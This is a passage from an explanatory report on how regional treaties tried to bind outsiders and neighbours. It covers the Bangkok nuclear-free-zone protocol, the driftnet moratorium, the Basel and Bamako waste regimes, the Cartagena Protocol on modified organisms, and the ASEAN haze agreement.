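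Under the protocol, each nuclear-weapon state would give members the same assurance as in Latin America and the South Pacific. It would also promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons anywhere within the zone, even when no ASEAN member is the target. For example, an American submarine in the Philippines' economic zone could not fire a nuclear missile at China or North Korea, and Russia could not attack an American warship there with a nuclear weapon.

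ASEAN's account, published in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) document *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, lists three objections from the nuclear powers. They object to including continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, whose boundaries in the South China Sea are unclear. They fear limits on the passage of nuclear-powered ships. They also reject the ban on using nuclear weapons within the zone, or from it against targets elsewhere.

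The treaty's text gives the least support to the objection about passage. Article 2 preserves every state's rights under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, including freedom of the high seas and passage through straits, and the treaty bans nuclear weapons rather than reactors. The objection to the ban on firing nuclear weapons from the zone is much stronger, because the protocol would clearly restrict what a submarine commander could do.

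According to NTI, the United States also wanted the right to be represented before the bodies that would judge compliance, and it considered the treaty ambiguous about port calls by ships that might carry nuclear weapons. The second concern has some basis. Article 7 lets each member admit such ships, but Article 3 forbids a member to allow another state to "possess or have control over" nuclear weapons in its territory, as it might aboard a visiting warship.

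### The signing that failed in 2012

ASEAN and the five nuclear powers hardly met for about a decade. In 2010 the Obama administration offered to consult on the protocol, and officials from all five powers met ASEAN representatives in August 2011. That November the two sides resolved their substantive differences, leaving only procedural matters, and the United States expected to sign in 2012. ASEAN scheduled a signing ceremony in Phnom Penh for that July.

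The signing never took place. France, Britain and Russia wanted to attach reservations, and ASEAN's foreign ministers postponed it to study them. Reports at the time said that France wanted to preserve its right of self-defence and Britain wanted freedom to reconsider if new threats from weapons of mass destruction emerged. Russia's reservation concerned members that let in foreign ships or aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, the same complaint Moscow had made about Latin America in 1978. NTI counts the United States among the powers with reservations, while ASEAN names only the other three. A second attempt, planned for that November, also failed.

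China was the exception. It had negotiated a separate memorandum with ASEAN to keep the treaty from affecting China's territorial claims, and was due to sign the memorandum in July 2012. ASEAN postponed that signing too, because it wanted all five powers to sign together and without reservations. It held that position until July 2023, when its foreign ministers agreed to explore letting a single power sign alone if that power first gave a written assurance that it would attach no reservations.

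In July 2025 China promised to sign on those terms. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said China would sign as soon as the documents were ready, according to Newswav's *Individual nuclear weapon states invited to sign SEANWFZ*. He had earlier said that Russia was also ready and the United States was still reviewing the treaty. Indonesia's foreign minister, Sugiono, told Antara News that China's accession would pave "the way for other nuclear-armed states to follow suit". Yet in May 2026, according to the Philippine broadcaster GMA News, ASEAN's leaders were still inviting any willing power to sign and encouraging their experts to keep talking to those with reservations. No signing had been reported by early December.

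### How members handle a suspected breach

The treaty is already in force among its members, whatever the nuclear powers do, and it has a detailed procedure for dealing with suspicions. Two bodies run it. The Commission consists of the members' foreign ministers, and senior officials from each country form an Executive Committee beneath it. Articles 12 to 14 and an annex set out the steps:

1. A member that doubts another's compliance asks it for clarification, directly or through the Executive Committee. The other state must reply without delay.
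2. A member can also ask the Committee to send a fact-finding mission, giving the place and the reasons for its suspicion. The Committee has three weeks to reject the request if it is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.
3. If the request stands, the Committee appoints three IAEA inspectors who are nationals of neither country. The accused state must give them prompt and unimpeded access, though it may protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to the treaty.
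4. The Committee considers the inspectors' report and decides whether there has been a breach. A state in breach must correct it within a reasonable time.
5. If that state fails or refuses to do so, the foreign ministers meet as the Commission and choose whatever measures they consider appropriate. They can refer the matter to the IAEA and, if it might endanger peace, to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

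The Commission first seeks consensus but, if it cannot reach one, decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, which is unusual for ASEAN. With all eleven voting, eight votes would be enough, so one government could not block a decision alone. But amendments, including changes to the protocol, require consensus with every member present. A single member can therefore block changes to the text that would meet the nuclear powers' objections.

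Members had a plausible reason to use the procedure in 2010, when an army defector from Myanmar, Sai Thein Win, brought out documents and photographs that he said came from a secret nuclear weapons programme. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, studied them for a broadcaster run by exiles and concluded that the equipment made little sense for any other purpose. Other specialists were less convinced, and Myanmar's government denied the allegation, which nobody has since proved. Under the treaty, members need only doubt another member's compliance to ask questions. Quiet diplomacy may have taken place, but no ASEAN member is publicly known to have requested a fact-finding mission or otherwise used the formal procedure.

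If a nuclear power commits a breach, Article 14 requires only that the Commission hold a special meeting to decide what to do. This applies to powers that have joined the protocol, and none currently has.

### Why the results differed

The United Nations has not published a full expert study of nuclear-free zones since 1975, when only the Latin American zone existed. In *Comprehensive study of the question of nuclear-weapon-free zones* (resolution 79/241, 2024), the UN General Assembly asked for a new study, covering how to strengthen existing zones and whether to create others. The resolution provided for up to 25 experts, but UNODA reports that lack of money cut the group to 15. They come from countries including Australia, New Zealand, Indonesia and Thailand, and from every nuclear-weapon state except the United States. Nakamitsu (2026), in *Opening Remarks at Side Event*, described the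 work as still under way in May. The group tentatively scheduled its final session for July and must report during the Assembly session that began in September 2026, but its conclusions do not appear to be public yet.

In the South Pacific, the dates strongly suggest that France signed the treaty's protocols because it no longer wanted to test. It refused them while it still had tests to carry out, then signed eight weeks after the last one. By then it had the data it needed to maintain its weapons by computer simulation, and it was about to accept a worldwide ban. The protests made the final series more difficult for France and may have shortened it, although Chirac said France stopped because it had learned what it needed. The treaty had been in force for more than nine years without stopping the tests.

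The protocol still has some legal value because France's promise not to test in the South Pacific is in force, while the worldwide test ban it also accepted is not. A future French government would have to withdraw from the protocol before resuming nuclear tests at Moruroa.

No such change of mind has occurred in Southeast Asia. The United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines in the early 1990s, which made port visits less contentious. But it still relies on ballistic-missile submarines, which are hard to destroy because they can hide and fire from almost anywhere at sea. The Bangkok protocol would prohibit their use in a large area. The Rarotonga protocols restrict the United States much less because they do not prohibit these submarines from firing from the high seas within the zone at a target outside it.

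The wider scope of the Bangkok text therefore explains a good deal of the resistance, but probably not all of it. In 2011 the five powers and ASEAN settled their substantive differences without changing the treaty's definition of the zone. The signing planned for 2012 then fell through over reservations. France and Britain had attached qualifying declarations to the South Pacific protocols, and the members there had accepted their signatures on those terms. ASEAN insisted on promises without exceptions and so far has received no promises of any kind.

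ASEAN's insistence on a joint signing also had a drawback. In the South Pacific, the Soviet Union and China signed nine years before the three Western powers, which left the Western governments exposed as holdouts. That did not make them sign, but it did the Forum no harm. ASEAN turned down the same opportunity with China in 2012.

The separate effect of the waters' strategic value is harder to judge. The Malacca Strait and the South China Sea carry much of the naval traffic between the Pacific and Indian Oceans, and the South Pacific has nothing comparable. But the Caribbean and the approaches to the Panama Canal mattered at least as much to the United States, and it joined the Latin American protocols once it was satisfied that its ships could pass. Valuable waters therefore do not rule out an agreement, though they give a navy more reason to contest an unclear clause. There are only three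 zones to compare, and the broadest text applies to some of the busiest waters, so the effect of the waters' value cannot be cleanly separated from that of the text's breadth.

China may be ready to sign because it would give up little by doing so. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so the assurance adds little to its stated policy, and signing would embarrass Washington. China also bases missile submarines on Hainan, at the northern edge of the South China Sea, and claims much of the water that Vietnam and the Philippines also claim. If it signs on the understanding that disputed waters lie outside the zone, its promise may not cover the waters where those submarines are most likely to patrol.

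## Driftnets, toxic waste and modified organisms: regional bans and global rules

The nuclear-free zones tried to bind outside powers through protocols. In three disputes over trade and the environment, governments took a regional position to a global forum and tried to make it a rule for everyone. Pacific states did this with driftnets and won a worldwide halt in about four years. African states wanted rich countries to stop exporting toxic waste to poor ones, and waited three decades for a treaty amendment banning such exports. African negotiators also led the developing countries in talks on genetically modified organisms. Those talks produced a treaty within four years, but several of the largest exporters never joined it.

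### Driftnets in the South Pacific

A driftnet hangs in the water and entangles whatever swims into it. Crews in the South Pacific joined five to ten nets into a wall about 40 kilometres long, set it in the afternoon and began hauling it in before dawn, according to Hewison (1993), in *The Convention for the Prohibition of Fishing with Long Driftnets*. They fished for albacore tuna but also caught dolphins, seabirds and turtles. Large numbers of Japanese and Taiwanese boats appeared in 1988, and their number almost doubled the following season. South Korean boats fished there too. Small island economies depended on tuna, and regional scientists warned that the fleets could wipe out the albacore within two years, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Drift-Net Fishing to Be Banned in S. Pacific* reported.

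The boats mostly fished on the high seas, outside the exclusive economic zones where the island states controlled fishing. But their home ports were in the North Pacific, so they needed fuel, food and somewhere to land their fish or transfer it to another ship. Japan's other tuna fleets also wanted licences to fish inside the islands' zones, which the islands could withhold.

In July 1989 the South Pacific Forum's *Tarawa Declaration on Driftnet Fishing* (1989) called for a regional ban, which "might then be a first step to a comprehensive ban". The Forum's leaders praised South Korea for deciding to withdraw and said that Japan and Taiwan had not responded. Four months later, representatives of 21 countries and territories adopted a convention in Wellington. Within days, New Zealand's ambassador to the United Nations had the conference's communiqué circulated there (Hercus (1989), in *Letter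 dated 28 November 1989 from the Permanent Representative of New Zealand*). The General Assembly was already considering a resolution on driftnets.

The Wellington Convention (*Convention for the Prohibition of Fishing with Long Driftnets in the South Pacific*) covers nets longer than 2.5 kilometres. Each party must stop its citizens and vessels from using them anywhere in the convention area, including the high seas. It must also ban them in its own waters and forbid ships to transfer driftnet catches there. The parties agreed to act against the "good standing" of any driftnetting vessel on a regional register of foreign fishing boats, so the vessel could lose its licence to fish in their zones. The convention needed only four ratifications and entered into force on 17 May 1991.

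The convention says that parties may "restrict" driftnetters' access to ports and services, but does not require them to. Hewison found that an earlier draft would have obliged them to deny access. In September 1989, before the convention, Auckland's harbour board passed a by-law banning driftnet vessels and any other ship belonging to the same companies. Its lawyers had told it that it lacked the power to do so, but the board wanted to push the national government into acting. It had to revoke the by-law the following March, but a 1991 Act of Parliament closed New Zealand's ports to driftnet vessels and the ships that supplied them. Australia achieved much the same by refusing the licences that foreign fishing boats needed to enter port. The Cook Islands and Tokelau did not mention ports in their driftnet laws.

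Other measures raised legal or political problems. New Zealand and Tokelau banned foreign vessels from carrying driftnets in their waters. Hewison thought that enforcing this against a boat passing through with its nets stowed would breach freedom of navigation. The convention also invites parties to ban imports of fish caught with driftnets. Papua New Guinea's law reform commission saw no simple way to tell how a foreign cannery's tuna had been caught, and expected the public to resent losing cheap tinned fish from Japan and Taiwan. An import ban by a large consumer market would have hurt the fleets far more.

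As in the Treaty of Rarotonga, the negotiators wrote protocols for outside powers. Japan said it would not sign them. South Korea had already withdrawn its boats but feared that signing would weaken its case for driftnetting in the North Pacific. Most governments did not recognise Taiwan, so the Forum's fisheries agency drafted an exchange of letters with a Taiwanese boat owners' association. By 1993 neither Japan nor South Korea had signed, and the association had not accepted the letters.

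The driftnet fleets still left the South Pacific. In late 1989 Japan said it would cut its fleet there from at least 60 boats to 20, Time reported. Japan then suspended the fishery for the 1990–91 season, a year before the United Nations deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan to Suspend Drift-Net Fishing in ‘90-’91 Season*. Taiwan agreed to stop by July 1991. The UN General Assembly (1991) later recorded that all large-scale driftnetting in the South Pacific had ended ahead of the deadline.

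### American pressure and the worldwide moratorium

The United Nations deadline came from a compromise in December 1989. The United States and seventeen other countries, several of them Pacific island states, had proposed a worldwide moratorium unless governments agreed that they could prevent unacceptable harm. Japan wanted a moratorium only where scientific data showed a need for one. Jenkins (1993), in *International Regulation of Driftnet Fishing*, points out that the two proposals put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

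The final text, *United Nations Resolution 44/225 On Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1989), refers to both the Tarawa Declaration and the Wellington Convention. It set a firmer rule for the South Pacific than for the rest of the world. It called for driftnetting in the South Pacific to end by 1 July 1991. Elsewhere it recommended moratoria by June 1992, which a region could avoid by adopting effective conservation measures based on a joint scientific analysis.

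But most of the boats were in the North Pacific, where the United States had a direct interest because driftnets set for squid also caught salmon from American rivers. A 1987 American law required the government to negotiate agreements placing scientific observers on foreign driftnet vessels. If a country had not reached an agreement by 29 June 1989, the commerce secretary had to "certify" that country, which allowed the president to embargo its fish products. Japan signed six days before the deadline. South Korea and Taiwan missed it and were certified, but the United States did not impose sanctions.

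The observers' findings weakened Japan's argument that the science was unsettled. In 1990 they recorded the catch of 74 Japanese squid boats, about a tenth of the fishery. The nets caught 7.9 million squid, but also 81,956 blue sharks, 30,464 seabirds and 1,758 dolphins.

In August 1991 the US Senate passed a bill to ban marine products from countries that continued driftnetting in defiance of the 1989 resolution. Japan was still resisting in October, when it circulated its own draft at the United Nations. On 25 November it reached a compromise with the United States, and its cabinet approved a moratorium the next day, according to the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Environmentalists Finally Hook Japan to End the Use of Drift Net Fishing* (1991). Japanese fishermen estimated that the moratorium would cost them and the squid processors $770 million a year. South Korea was now the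 last major holdout in the Pacific. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Korea Pressed to Ban Drift Nets* (1991) reported a South Korean diplomat's complaint that the country's ageing boats would be fit only for hauling rubbish.

On 20 December 1991 the General Assembly adopted resolution 46/215 without a vote. It asked governments to halve driftnet fishing on the high seas by the end of June 1992 and to stop it entirely by 31 December.

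The influence of American trade threats differed between the two oceans. Japan announced its withdrawal from the South Pacific more than a year before the Senate passed its bill, and the 1987 law concerned American fish in the North Pacific. The island states therefore probably deserve most of the credit for clearing driftnets from their own region, helped by the deadline that they and Washington had won at the United Nations. Japan also gave up little by leaving. It had about 450 driftnet boats in the North Pacific, according to Time, and its cuts in the South Pacific did not affect them.

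Ending the North Pacific fishery was a much larger concession, and Japan made it only when it faced losing part of the American market. Tennyson, in *Japan and Taiwan to quit drift netting*, credited both years of international lobbying and the recent threat of sanctions. Jenkins argues that driftnetting would still have been flourishing without pressure from opposing nations. The Pacific states contributed a tested text and an early example of a ban, but they had no comparable way to make Japan give up 450 boats.

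The United States also did most of the enforcement. The 1991 resolution was not binding and carried no penalties. In November 1992 President Bush signed a law that would deny driftnetting countries access to American ports and fish markets and, if that failed, could restrict their other exports. Some boats kept driftnetting illegally, often under the flag of another country, and in May 1993 the US Coast Guard sent home two Chinese boats suspected of driftnetting. By December 1994, governments at the United Nations were welcoming "substantial progress", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing and Its Impact on the Living Marine Resources*.

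### Toxic waste at Koko and the Basel Convention

In 1987 and 1988, ships brought thousands of drums of Italian industrial waste to Koko, a small river port in Nigeria. An Italian businessman had rented a yard there from a local man for about $100 a month. Some of the drums leaked, and some contained PCBs, toxic oils once common in electrical equipment. Nigerian students in Italy read about the shipments and alerted newspapers at home in June 1988. Nigeria recalled its ambassador from Rome and seized an Italian freighter, and Italy agreed to take the waste back.

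Koko was one of several such schemes. Stricter rules had made waste disposal more expensive in Europe and North America, so brokers could make large profits by finding a poor country to accept the waste. They offered Guinea-Bissau contracts worth several times its annual national income. In May 1988 the Organization of African Unity (OAU), which then represented nearly all African states, declared such dumping a crime against Africa.

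Governments were already negotiating a global treaty on the waste trade. African delegations wanted it to ban exports from rich countries to poor ones. The exporting countries preferred to regulate the trade, and their view prevailed in the Basel Convention of March 1989. Its main rule is prior informed consent, under which nobody may ship hazardous waste until the importing state knows what it is and has agreed to take it. This is also the mechanism that a government might consider for imported AI models. The procedure has four steps:

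1. The exporting state notifies the importing state in writing, or has the exporter do so, and describes the waste, the route and the planned disposal. Any transit states must also receive this notice.
2. The importing state consents, with or without conditions, refuses, or asks for more information. If it does not reply, the shipment cannot go ahead.
3. The exporting state must also have confirmation of a contract that commits the disposer to handle the waste safely. Only then may it let the shipment leave.
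4. If the exporter obtained consent by fraud or did not seek it, the exporting state must ensure that the waste is taken back, normally within 30 days, or safely disposed of in some other way.

A party can also ban all imports of hazardous waste. Once it has told the other parties, they must stop their exporters from shipping such waste to it. On paper, any African state that joined could therefore ban the waste and make European governments help enforce the ban.

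African governments still considered consent inadequate and held back their signatures at the Basel conference. They doubted that a small environment ministry could check what was in a drum, and a poorly paid official might take a bribe to sign. A government in debt could also knowingly accept the waste, as Guinea-Bissau nearly did, and leave its citizens to live with it. Exporters could avoid the strictest scrutiny by describing a cargo as material for recycling. Opponents of a ban argued that some countries had real recycling industries, and that a ban would deny them materials and the right to decide for themselves. Both sides appealed to sovereignty, but African states were asking for protection against decisions their own officials might make.

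They soon got part of what they wanted from Europe. In December 1989 the European Community signed the fourth Lomé Convention, a trade and aid agreement with some seventy African, Caribbean and Pacific states. The Community agreed to prohibit exports of hazardous and radioactive waste to these states, and they agreed not to accept such waste from anyone else.

### The Bamako Convention and the Basel Ban

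In January 1991, OAU members adopted the Bamako Convention, which bans importing hazardous waste into Africa for any reason, including recycling. Parties must treat such imports as a crime. The convention also covers products that their country of manufacture has banned for health or environmental reasons, and radioactive waste, which Basel mostly leaves to other treaties. Waste can still move between African parties, but only with prior informed consent.

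The Bamako Convention binds only African states, so it could ban waste imports but could not require European or American governments to stop exporting it. The convention entered into force in 1998, but its parties did not hold their first conference until 2013, and for those fifteen years the ban had hardly any working institutions.

The African position had more influence inside the Basel Convention. Developing countries, with the Nordic states and Greenpeace, kept pressing for an export ban. In 1994 the parties agreed by consensus that members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, should stop sending hazardous waste to non-members. Exports for final disposal were to end at once, and exports for recycling by the end of 1997. Some exporting countries questioned whether the decision was legally binding, so in September 1995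 the parties adopted the ban as an amendment to the treaty and extended it to the European Community and Liechtenstein.

The amendment took 24 years to enter into force, partly because nobody could agree how many ratifications it needed. Article 17 of the convention requires acceptance by "at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them". The phrase is circular, since everyone who has accepted an amendment has accepted it. There were two workable readings:

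- **Fixed number:** Three-quarters of the states that were parties in 1995 had to ratify. There were 87 of them, so the amendment needed 66 ratifications from within that group.
- **Moving number:** Three-quarters of the parties at the time of counting had to ratify. The target then rose whenever a new state joined the convention. With 187 parties in 2019, it would have been 141.

In 2004 the UN's lawyers favoured using the moving number, the usual practice when a treaty is unclear. That made the ban look unlikely to enter into force. Indonesia and Switzerland led talks to break the deadlock, and in 2011 the parties agreed by consensus to use the fixed number. Even then, ratifications by states that had joined the convention after 1995 did not count towards the 66. Croatia provided the last ratification needed in September 2019, and the ban entered into force on 5 December. By then 97 parties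 had ratified it.

The delay mattered less in Europe because the European Union had applied the ban in its own law since 1998. Japan, Canada and Australia had not accepted the amendment when it took effect, and the United States has never ratified the Basel Convention. The regional campaign changed the law for one large group of exporters fairly quickly but left others free to ship waste to any country whose government consented.

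### The Probo Koala in Abidjan

In 2006 a European company's waste reached West Africa despite these rules. The commodity trader Trafigura had chartered a tanker, the *Probo Koala*, and used caustic soda to clean cheap, sulphur-rich petrol on board, which left several hundred cubic metres of foul-smelling waste. In July the ship began to unload it in Amsterdam, but the treatment company found it more contaminated than expected and greatly increased its price. Trafigura refused to pay, and the Dutch authorities let the ship reload the waste and leave.

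In August the ship reached Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire. A newly licensed local company took the waste for a small fraction of the new Amsterdam price, and its lorries dumped the waste at sites around the city at night. More than 100,000 people sought medical treatment. Ivorian authorities attributed at least fifteen deaths to the waste, but Trafigura denied that it could have caused deaths or serious illness.

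The Ban Amendment was not yet in force, but that does not explain what happened, because Côte d'Ivoire was a party to both the Basel and Bamako conventions, and EU law already prohibited exporting such waste from the Netherlands to a country outside the OECD. Trafigura's defence relied partly on describing the cargo as ordinary tank washings, since Basel excludes waste from a ship's normal operations, which a separate treaty on marine pollution covers. But the Dutch authorities knew the waste was unusual while the ship was in port, and they still let the ship leave. In Abidjan, officials had allowed a company with no proper treatment facilities to accept the waste.

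National courts imposed most of the punishment. An Ivorian court sentenced the head of the local company to twenty years in prison. Trafigura paid the Ivorian government about $200 million in 2007, without admitting liability, in a settlement that protected it from further legal action by the state. In 2010 a Dutch court fined Trafigura €1 million for illegally exporting the waste and concealing how dangerous it was. In 2023 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Côte d'Ivoire had violated the victims' rights to life, health and an effective remedy. No treaty body imposed a penalty. The case supports the African argument that written consent is a weak protection where officials cannot check a cargo, but it also shows that a ban is weak when a port in a rich country fails to enforce it.

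### Modified organisms and the Cartagena Protocol

Negotiations on genetically modified organisms began in 1996 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty. The United States, Argentina and Canada soon grew almost all of the world's modified crops. Most African countries had neither the crops nor laws to regulate them. Their governments worried that modified seed could spread into local varieties and wild plants, and that they would have no say in whether it entered the country.

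The African group prepared a full draft early in the talks. Its chief negotiator, the Ethiopian scientist Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, became the spokesman for the Like-Minded Group, which included most developing countries. They wanted importing states to approve every modified organism in advance, and they wanted rules on liability for harm. The United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay opposed them as the Miami Group. The United States had never ratified the biodiversity convention and so could not join its protocol, but it took part as an observer and worked through its allies.

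The talks were meant to end in Cartagena in February 1999, but the Miami Group rejected a text that most other governments were ready to accept. Its main objection concerned grain. Exporters mix harvests from many farms in the same silos and ships, so a requirement to get approval for every modified variety would have forced them to keep crops apart or risk losing sales. The talks resumed and produced the Cartagena Protocol in Montreal in January 2000. It gave developing countries the consent procedure they wanted for seeds, while exporters secured a weaker rule for bulk grain.

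The consent procedure, called advance informed agreement, applies the first time an exporter sends a particular living modified organism, such as seeds for planting or live fish, to a country for release into the environment. The exporter or its government must first send a notification with details of the organism and a risk assessment. The importing state has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and 270 days from receipt to decide. It can approve the import, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Time spent waiting for extra information does not count toward the deadline. The importing state can also require the exporter to carry out and pay for a risk assessment.

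Missing a deadline does not count as consent, so an exporter cannot win approval by waiting. This matters for a ministry with few scientists. The protocol also lets a state refuse an organism when the scientific evidence about its risks is uncertain. Exporters feared that governments would use this clause to protect their own farmers from competition.

Modified crops shipped in bulk for food, animal feed or processing are exempt from this procedure. When a country approves such a crop for its own market, it has 15 days to post the details on a shared website, the Biosafety Clearing-House. Other countries must then notice the entry and decide whether to restrict the crop under their own laws. A developing country without such a law can declare that it will decide within 270 days, after a risk assessment. Shipping papers initially had to state only that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms.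 The importing government therefore has to find out about grain for itself and act, whereas seed exporters have to approach it and wait, even though whole maize shipped as grain can also be planted.

African experts tried to close this gap with a model law for African countries to adopt, which they completed in 2001, after the protocol. It would require approval for all imports of modified organisms and their products, including grain, and would make suppliers strictly liable for damage. In 2003 the African Union, the OAU's successor, urged its members to use it. A model law has no force until a parliament passes it, and many countries passed weaker laws or took years to pass any. Ethiopia, Tewolde's own country, adopted a very strict law in 2009 and relaxed it in 2015 so that it could test modified cotton.

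The protocol entered into force in 2003 and has more than 170 parties, including Brazil, now one of the largest growers of modified crops. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia are not parties, so the protocol does not require their governments to make exporters send notifications or to post their approvals, though some do so voluntarily. An importing party can still apply its own law to American maize at its border, and a trader that wants to sell there must comply. In 2002, before the protocol was in force, Zambia refused American food aid containing modified maize during a severe food shortage. But importers lose the exporting government's help with enforcement, which is most valuable to countries with few inspectors.

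A treaty that exporters have not joined may also give an importing state little legal protection in a trade dispute with them. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a World Trade Organization case against the European Union over its delays in approving modified crops. The EU cited the Cartagena Protocol in its defence. In 2006 the panel ruled that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because it was not in force for the three countries bringing the case. The panel also found that the EU had delayed approvals unduly.

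### Why driftnets were the fast case

The driftnet dispute was the only one of the three in which a government with a very large consumer market threatened to punish those who ignored the new rule. The United States was willing to make that threat because driftnets harmed its own salmon fishery and it had almost nothing to lose from a ban. In the disputes over waste and modified crops, it sided with the exporters. The European Union eventually supported the ban on waste exports and accepted the consent rules for modified seed, but it did not threaten to close its market to countries that did not join.

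The holders also had less to lose from a driftnet ban. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had about a thousand large driftnet boats in the Pacific between them and could catch tuna and some squid by other methods. The waste trade, by contrast, served whole industries, and modified maize and soya were becoming major exports. The driftnet ban was also easier to enforce, because a ship carrying 40 kilometres of net is hard to disguise, whereas a broker can relabel a drum of chemicals.

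Legal form explains part of the difference. The General Assembly set a date for the moratorium without needing ratification, while the Basel amendment took decades to get enough ratifications. But a quick, non-binding decision was not enough by itself. The Basel parties adopted one in 1994, and reluctant exporters disputed its legal force. Japan could have made the same objection to the driftnet resolution, but it would have risked its fish exports to the United States.

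## The Southeast Asian haze agreement

Southeast Asia's haze starts inside the region, whereas the driftnet fleets and waste brokers came from outside the regions that wanted to stop them. In dry years, fires in Indonesia send smoke over Singapore, Malaysia and Brunei for weeks at a time, and occasionally as far as Thailand and the Philippines. ASEAN has had a treaty against this haze since 2003, and Indonesia has belonged to it since 2015, but the haze returned in 2026.

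The thickest smoke comes from peat, a soil of half-rotted plants that can be several metres deep. Undrained peat is waterlogged and hardly burns, but plantation companies and small farmers dig canals to drain it for oil palm and pulpwood. Many clear the land with fire because machinery costs more. Dried peat can smoulder underground for weeks, and often only heavy rain puts it out. The worst years tend to come with El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to Indonesia.

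Neighbouring governments can close schools and hand out masks, but they cannot put out a fire in Sumatra. Singapore cannot count on cloud seeding to clear its own air, because the rain might fall somewhere else, as its environment minister explained in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Transboundary Haze* (Fu, 2026). Indonesia also suffers from the haze. Singapore's Ministry of Sustainability and the Environment (2014) blamed companies that burn forest for short-term profit and said that local people had suffered most. Some of those companies are Malaysian or Singaporean, so the neighbours also earn money from the plantations.

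### From the 1997 fires to a treaty

Smoke from Indonesia had reached its neighbours since at least the 1970s, but the fires of 1997 and 1998 were much larger. They burned several million hectares in Sumatra and Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Malaysia declared an emergency in Sarawak, one of its states on Borneo, and President Suharto publicly apologised to the neighbouring countries. Estimates of the damage ranged from about $4.5 billion to $9 billion, and Indonesia bore most of it.

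In December 1997 ASEAN's environment ministers adopted a non-binding Regional Haze Action Plan, under which Malaysia led on prevention, Singapore on monitoring and Indonesia on firefighting. The members then negotiated a treaty, the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution. They signed it in Kuala Lumpur on 10 June 2002, and it entered into force in 2003, as Bernama's *ASEAN Urged To Review Haze Pact, Adopt Enforceable Regional Action Plan* (2026) recounts.

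The treaty needed only six ratifications to take effect, and Indonesia's was not among them. Latin America's nuclear treaty also started with a core of willing states, but each new member gave up something important, the right to have nuclear weapons. Without Indonesia, the haze treaty mainly bound countries that were breathing the smoke. It did cover fires in Thailand and Myanmar, which cause a separate haze over the Mekong countries early each year.

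Indonesia's government signed the agreement in 2002, but its parliament rejected ratification in 2008. Joining offered Indonesia little that it could not get by staying out, and legislators wanted something in return, such as more help from Singapore and Malaysia against illegal logging and timber smuggling. They also resented being lectured by countries whose companies owned some of the plantations, and the palm oil industry had powerful political allies.

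The haze of June 2013 increased political pressure on Indonesia to ratify the treaty. Singapore's air pollution index reached a record 401, where anything above 300 is hazardous, and Indonesia's President Yudhoyono apologised and promised to press for ratification. Indonesia's parliament approved the treaty in September 2014, six weeks after Singapore passed a law against foreign polluters. Indonesia was the last ASEAN member to deposit its ratification, in January 2015, and later that year it had its worst fires since 1997.

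### What the treaty requires

The treaty covers haze that starts wholly or partly in one member state and drifts into another, according to the definitions in the text coded by Université Laval. It sets no threshold for how much smoke counts. Under Article 2, the treaty aims to "prevent and monitor" such pollution, and Article 3 affirms each state's right to exploit its own resources and its responsibility not to harm others. ASEAN's published copy also requires precautionary measures against serious or irreversible damage "even without full scientific certainty".

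Article 4 contains the main duties. The parties must cooperate on preventing and monitoring haze and must pass whatever laws they need to carry out the agreement. A state where a fire starts must also respond promptly when an affected neighbour asks for information or consultations. This is the neighbours' clearest right under the treaty, but it does not entitle them to have the fire put out.

Later articles require each party to monitor its fire-prone areas, control burning and keep firefighting equipment ready. They also promote a "zero burning policy", which the treaty defines loosely enough to permit some controlled burning. No article sets a numerical limit on the area that may burn or the smoke that may cross a border, so a neighbouring state would find it hard to prove a breach even if there were a court to hear the case.

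Under Article 12, a country with fires may request assistance and others may offer it, but nobody may send firefighters or aircraft without that country's consent. Under Article 13, the country also directs the foreign teams once they arrive. Most disaster agreements have a similar consent rule, since few governments would let foreign crews in uninvited. With haze, though, a government's decision to accept or refuse help also affects people in other countries.

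Under Article 27, parties that disagree about whether one of them has complied must settle the matter "amicably by consultation or negotiation". The treaty provides no court, arbitration, inspections or penalties. The parties can add protocols with stricter standards, as European states did with acid rain, but they need consensus and have added none.

The same governments had accepted inspections and majority votes in the Bangkok Treaty, probably because they thought anyone was less likely to use them there. No ASEAN government expected to be caught building a nuclear bomb, but Indonesia could expect complaints about smoke almost every dry season.

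### Alert levels and the missing coordinating centre

The ASEAN Specialised Meteorological Centre, based in Singapore, watches for fires by satellite. It counts hotspots, which are places warm enough to suggest burning, and combines the counts with forecasts of wind and rain. Level 1 of its alert scale marks the dry season. The centre raises the alert to Level 2 when fires and smoke increase and the weather favours more, and to Level 3, the highest, when heavy smoke is crossing borders or there is a serious risk that it will.

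According to the environment ministers' statement published by ASEAN (2025), the meteorological centre issued a Level 3 alert for the Mekong region on 17 March 2025, when smoke covered many parts of the region. It raised the alert for the south to Level 2 on 19 July and lowered it back to Level 1 on 12 August as wetter weather arrived. These warnings help governments prepare, but even the highest level does not oblige a country to accept help or to fight its fires differently.

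Satellites also cannot show who controls the burning land. To find out, investigators need maps of concessions, the areas that a government has licensed to companies. ASEAN's leaders approved a shared monitoring system in 2013 that was meant to use such maps, but Indonesia and Malaysia cited legal obstacles to publishing theirs. In September 2026, a group of Southeast Asian parliamentarians was still asking for the maps to be published, according to Bernama's *ASEAN Needs To Review Mechanisms To Handle Transboundary Haze* (2026).

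The treaty's second institution has taken much longer. Article 5 created an ASEAN Coordinating Centre for Transboundary Haze Pollution Control to collect national reports and pass on requests for help. The article leaves the first response to national authorities, and a country asks the centre for assistance only after declaring an emergency. Despite this limited role, the centre did not open, and the ASEAN Secretariat handled some of its work in the meantime.

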